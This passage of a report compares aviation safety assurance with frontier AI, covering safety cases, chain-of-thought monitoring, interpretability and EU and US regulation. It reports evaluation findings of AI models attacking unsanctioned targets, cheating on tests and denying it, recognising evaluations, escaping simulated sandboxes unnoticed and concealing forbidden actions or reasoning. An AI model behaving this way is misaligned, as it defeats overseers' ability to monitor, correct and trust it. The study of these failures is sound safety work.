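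The simplified Pong experiment supports her, because once the team had a tree that played perfectly and a proof that it never loses, they had no safety reason to keep the network.

Cima and colleagues leave simpler, transparent models out of their survey because they assume these could not perform well enough. This is reasonable for their example, a network that detects aircraft in camera images. Rudin's group has designed networks that make decisions by comparing inputs with learned examples, but Cima and colleagues note that a person still could not work through the networks' calculations.

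For a controller with a few measured inputs, an applicant could test the assumption by training a tree and reporting how much worse it performs than the controller. A regulator should not treat a poor result as final. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance, so a better method might narrow the difference.

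According to *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022), NASA's F-15 flights showed that complexity and unpredictable behaviour after unexpected failures could be serious concerns, especially on crewed aircraft. In 2009 NASA began another programme, partly to find simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify to a safety-critical level. EASA has also noticed that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants toward AI based on explicit knowledge.

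Some designs, such as the "Safety Layer" proposal, could use both kinds of model, with a network handling the car's perception and a decision tree choosing its actions. An auditor could see exactly which of the tree's rules made the car brake or swerve. If the network misses a pedestrian, however, the tree will follow its rules correctly and the car will not brake. The tree would make the cause of such an accident easier to find, but it would not reduce the evidence needed about the network's perception.

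## What this implies for frontier AI

Four conditions made the vehicles in earlier sections easier to judge. Engineers could state where a vehicle would operate and define harm in terms they could count. The vehicle usually had a safe state to fall back to, such as standing still on a taxiway. Its design also stayed fixed long enough for people to gather data about it. Frontier models often meet none of these conditions, so the same kinds of evidence can show much less about them.

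### A taxiing aircraft and a coding agent

We can compare a neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centreline with a general-purpose coding agent. The agent is a frontier model that takes a programmer's request, then edits files, runs commands and reads the results, sometimes for hours, until the job is done.

| Condition | Taxiing aircraft | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating domain | Listed airports, speeds, weather and light | Any request in any programming language, plus whatever text the agent finds in files, some of which an attacker may have planted |
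| Measurable harm | Leaving the taxiway or hitting something | Deleted data, help for a criminal, or a security hole that nobody notices for a year |
| Safe state | Brake to a stop | Discard the changes, if the agent worked on a copy. Nobody can take back a leaked password |
| Fixed design | Frozen until the next approved version | A new model every few months, with changes to its tools and instructions in between |

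The agent's one advantage is the amount of data it produces. A million copies working around the clock would complete three billion hours in 125 days, enough to test a failure rate of one in a billion hours (section 1). But the model might be replaced before then. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest model in early September 2026. By 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had already published tests of its successor in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

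Somebody would also have to notice every failure during those 125 days, including the security holes. The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random. If an odd phrase makes the agent reveal passwords, it might turn up by accident once in a billion requests, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. Among the vehicles, air combat comes closest to this situation (section 5).

### How the evidence from vehicles carries over

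Training records are much less useful without a bounded domain, because nobody can list the conditions that a general-purpose agent's data should represent. They still help in checking whether a test question was in the training data, just as Daedalean's archive showed which runways its network had seen.

Proofs about the model itself are out of reach. The winning verifier in section 3 struggled even with tiny transformers, and frontier models are many orders of magnitude larger. Nobody can write "never does anything harmful" as a set of inequalities. Proofs about the agent's work are more promising. An agent can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, trusted checker can then check the proof, regardless of how the agent produced it. Somebody still has to get the specification right.

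Run-time monitors are difficult to apply to software because it has no equivalent of a braking distance. Deleting a folder may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what is in it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to use another language model as the monitor. This model can interpret an unfamiliar command, but unlike the monitor in a simplex architecture, which engineers can verify, it is a learned component. It therefore needs evidence of its own and may share the agent's blind spots.

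A company can restore some of the conditions by narrowing what the agent may do. Suppose the agent works on a copy of one program, without internet access, and a programmer reviews every change before it goes into use. The domain is then fairly small, and reviewers can safely discard the bad changes they find and count them. A thousand good changes would be reasonable evidence for continuing that arrangement, but poor evidence for giving the same model access to a bank's live systems.

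### What developers and governments test now

Most current evidence comes from two kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do when asked to try, such as breaking into a computer network. An alignment test measures whether the model does things its instructions did not authorise.

AISI's capability tests include Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. AISI found that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could break in. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so the result applies to the model, not the product that customers use. Aviation engineers make a similar distinction when they test a controller without its monitor.

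The alignment test was a response to real incidents in which AI agents, asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, attacked systems outside it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which the institute ran before the model's public release. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on, so it can harm many victims at once. Another language model simulated the whole exercise, so no attack could reach a real target. GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. But the safeguards were again off, and the model may behave differently outside a simulation.

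AISI has no legal power to block a release. OpenAI released the model, and AISI published these results on 28 September.

Frontier models can also make their own test results unreliable by looking for ways around a test, which a runway network can't do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most denied it when asked.

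Developers publish many of their results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, tests and known problems. A system card can contain most of the evidence for a safety case, but it usually lacks the argument that this evidence is sufficient for a stated use. The company that wants to release the model also chooses which tests to include.

Incident reports show that a kind of failure is possible, which is valuable when nobody had thought of it. They rarely show how often it happens, because few state how many times an agent did similar work without failing.

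### Whether anyone must approve a model

In the European Union and the United States, a developer can legally release a frontier model without a regulator's approval.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four main duties that the EU AI Act sets for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models: evaluating the models, assessing and reducing "systemic" risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet these duties. Like DO-178C, it is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in another way, though with more paperwork.

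Under the code, a provider must give the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the report covers the risks the provider identified, its analysis of them and its safeguards. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It must also keep technical documentation, including details of the training data, for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

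The provider does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report, but the Office can later demand changes, restrict a model or impose a fine. Under the timetable in Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office gained enforcement powers over new models in August 2026 and will gain them over older ones a year later. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the best methods for ensuring safety remain "an evolving challenge", so the Office has no settled standard to compare a report with.

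California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

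SB 53 sets a measurable threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But a regulator that waited to count such incidents would learn that a model was dangerous only after a disaster. Aviation avoids this by also tracking smaller failures, such as a loss of safety margin, which happen more often and give earlier warning.

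*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the Californian approach as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report concedes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

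Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for AI models (Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*). It instead calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

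Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A company may well hesitate to refuse a request from a government that can hurt it in other ways. But a type-approval authority has to apply known criteria, and nobody outside this scheme knows its criteria or which models it covers.

China has gone further since 2023 by requiring companies to complete a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public, although the rules focus heavily on what content the service may produce.

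### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case could turn test results into an argument that others can check. AISI began work on safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, and its researchers started with the easiest argument, that a model cannot cause serious harm because it lacks the ability. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for this argument, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker and breaks each one into tasks the model would have to perform. The developer then designs tests of those tasks and argues that the risk is acceptably low because the model fails them.

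The argument depends on how hard the testers tried. A model that fails with one set of tools may succeed with a better set a month later, so the developer also has to show that outsiders could not get much better results from it. In 2026 the larger problem is that the models no longer fail. AISI describes Zero Energy as its hardest exercise of this kind, and two OpenAI models have solved it. A developer can hardly argue that such a model is unable to attack a company's network, so it has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Both claims are much harder to test.

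AISI's templates and sketches are research, and its researchers present them as incomplete. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that if AI advances quickly, companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, because they would not accept the delay this work would cause. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, had objected more generally years earlier that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways in which it is dangerous. Her objection is stronger when the author of the safety case is competing to release the next model.

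Safety cases can be useful even if Greenblatt's prediction is right. A company that tries to write one and can't finish it learns which claim it can't support, and this is useful if the company is willing to let the gap affect its decision.

### Bloomfield and Rushby on guards

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked for decades on dependable systems, which are systems people can justifiably rely on, such as flight controls. In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that engineers have traditionally had to understand a critical component thoroughly before trusting it, and that this is not feasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes, as in run-time assurance.

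Bloomfield and Rushby's second demand, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), is that each step of reasoning in a safety case be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the statements supporting it are true. The argument "The agent passed 10,000 tests, so it is safe to release" is not deductive. To make it so, a developer would have to add at least two statements: that the tests resemble real use, and that the agent behaves the same way in real use as in tests.

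The second addition would be an almost trivial claim for a runway network, but it is a serious one for a frontier model. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one set of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Deductive steps do not remove that doubt, but anyone using them has to write it down and find evidence about it.

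Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards share a weakness with the monitors in section 4, since a guard that has to perceive the world may itself need machine learning. A guard for a coding agent would have to recognise a subtle security hole in unfamiliar code, which simple software can only partly do. Customers also pay for a general-purpose model because it can do jobs that nobody listed in advance, and a guard that blocks everything outside a list removes much of that value. That loss may be acceptable in a hospital or a power station.

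### Written reasoning as a readable account

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles the explanation that a neural network normally lacks, but its value as evidence depends on how accurately it reflects the computation that produces the answer. The interpretable surrogates in section 9 have the same problem.

A model's chain of thought is often useful anyway, because a model that has to write down the intermediate steps of a hard task leaves a record of them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading this record can catch misbehaviour far better than watching only actions and final answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this opportunity for monitoring unique but possibly fragile,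 and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues roughly measured how faithfully models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. They added hints to test questions and picked out the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the questions were easy enough to answer without much writing. Still, the experiment shows that reasoning can read well and leave out what decided the answer.

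AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make written reasoning useful are weakening. The institute measured three things, and 凤凰网科技 gives the figures:

- **Reasoning without writing.** AISI gave models maths problems and did not let them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes.
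- **Control over the text.** When told to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so more successfully than older ones. They still found it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Escaping notice.** AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models.

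The last figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. With those included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The first two results measure only what models can do on request, and AISI gives no figure for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

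The November study from OpenAI looks for causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how the stages of a model's development affect two of the same abilities, reasoning without writing and control over the written reasoning. The first improves as a model gets better at predicting text, which researchers measure by perplexity. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then:

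perplexity = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lowering perplexity is a main goal of the first stage of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that low perplexity is strongly correlated with the ability to reason without writing the steps down. Developers may therefore be unable to keep written reasoning as evidence without giving up some of the progress they are competing for.

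OpenAI also found that some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In March, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and called this good news. It describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. But it expects more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

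*Astra is hard to monitor* notes that, according to GPT-6 Astra's system card, monitoring the chain of thought works substantially less well for Astra than for its predecessor, Sol. This is a problem for OpenAI's safety cases, because the company calls monitorability a core pillar of them. A safety case that was sound for one model could fail for the next even if the argument stayed the same.

A regulator could at least require developers to report the trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes four indicators: whether the reasoning text is natural, whether it is faithful, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitor. An audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European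 code of practice already includes monitorability in what signatories report to the AI Office.

Written reasoning, like the explanations in section 8, is better evidence that a fault exists than that none does. If an agent writes that it will hide a failed test from the user, its developer should take that seriously. But finding nothing of the kind in 10,000 records doesn't establish that the model is honest, because it may be able to hide a failed test without writing down that it will.

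### Looking inside the model before release

Interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal activity directly, has begun to appear in pre-release assessments. In the September 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns connected with recognising a test. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good results came partly from recognising the tests. Like the tyre-mark experiment in section 8, this work tested an explanation by changing something and measuring the effect.

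In April 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described rare cases in which early versions took a forbidden action and appeared to cover it up. Patterns associated with concealment were active inside the model at the time, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. This internal evidence helped to settle whether the model was concealing what it had done.

Neither finding determined whether Anthropic released the model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 but restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of that model's hacking ability. Interpretability helped researchers interpret other tests of both models, but neither system card presents it as a test that the model had to pass. Using it as one would require knowing how often it misses a pattern that matters, and the saliency maps in section 8 are a reason not to assume that a convincing picture is accurate.

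### Whether to demand aviation's standard

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe before release, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. He argues that the potential harm is at least as great, and that a developer that cannot produce the evidence should wait until it can. On this view, the difficulty of meeting the four conditions is a reason for caution, just as aviation regulators would not approve an aircraft that was too complicated to test.

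Critics reply that a model is not much like an aircraft. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the harm depends on who uses it and with what access. A model that writes a convincing email might be helping a salesman or a fraudster, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two. By this reasoning, it makes little sense to certify a model for all uses.

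They are right about misuse of that kind, but their argument is weaker for agents. When GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets in AISI's simulations, no user had asked it to. That tendency could appear in many products that use the model, so somebody should test for it before release, and the developer is best placed to do so.

The one-in-a-billion limit is of little use for frontier AI, because it depends on a known accident rate and a limited number of catastrophic failures (section 1), and frontier AI has neither. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Until those tools exist, if regulators required a probability, developers would mostly invent the numbers. A slow approval process would also be a problem, because models are out of date within months.

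Aviation regulators require more evidence when a failure would do more harm, and this approach doesn't depend on such numbers. A company that wants an agent to run part of a power grid could be required to restrict the agent's actions, provide a fallback and freeze the model, and the grid's existing regulator could refuse permission. Much less evidence would be enough for an agent that drafts code changes for a programmer to review.

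General release is harder because the developer cannot know every way the model will be used. The developer could still state before testing which results would delay the release, and give that statement to a body with the authority to enforce it. The statement could go in the EU's Model Report. At present the AI Office can act on what it reads in the report, but the developer can release the model before the office has finished reading.
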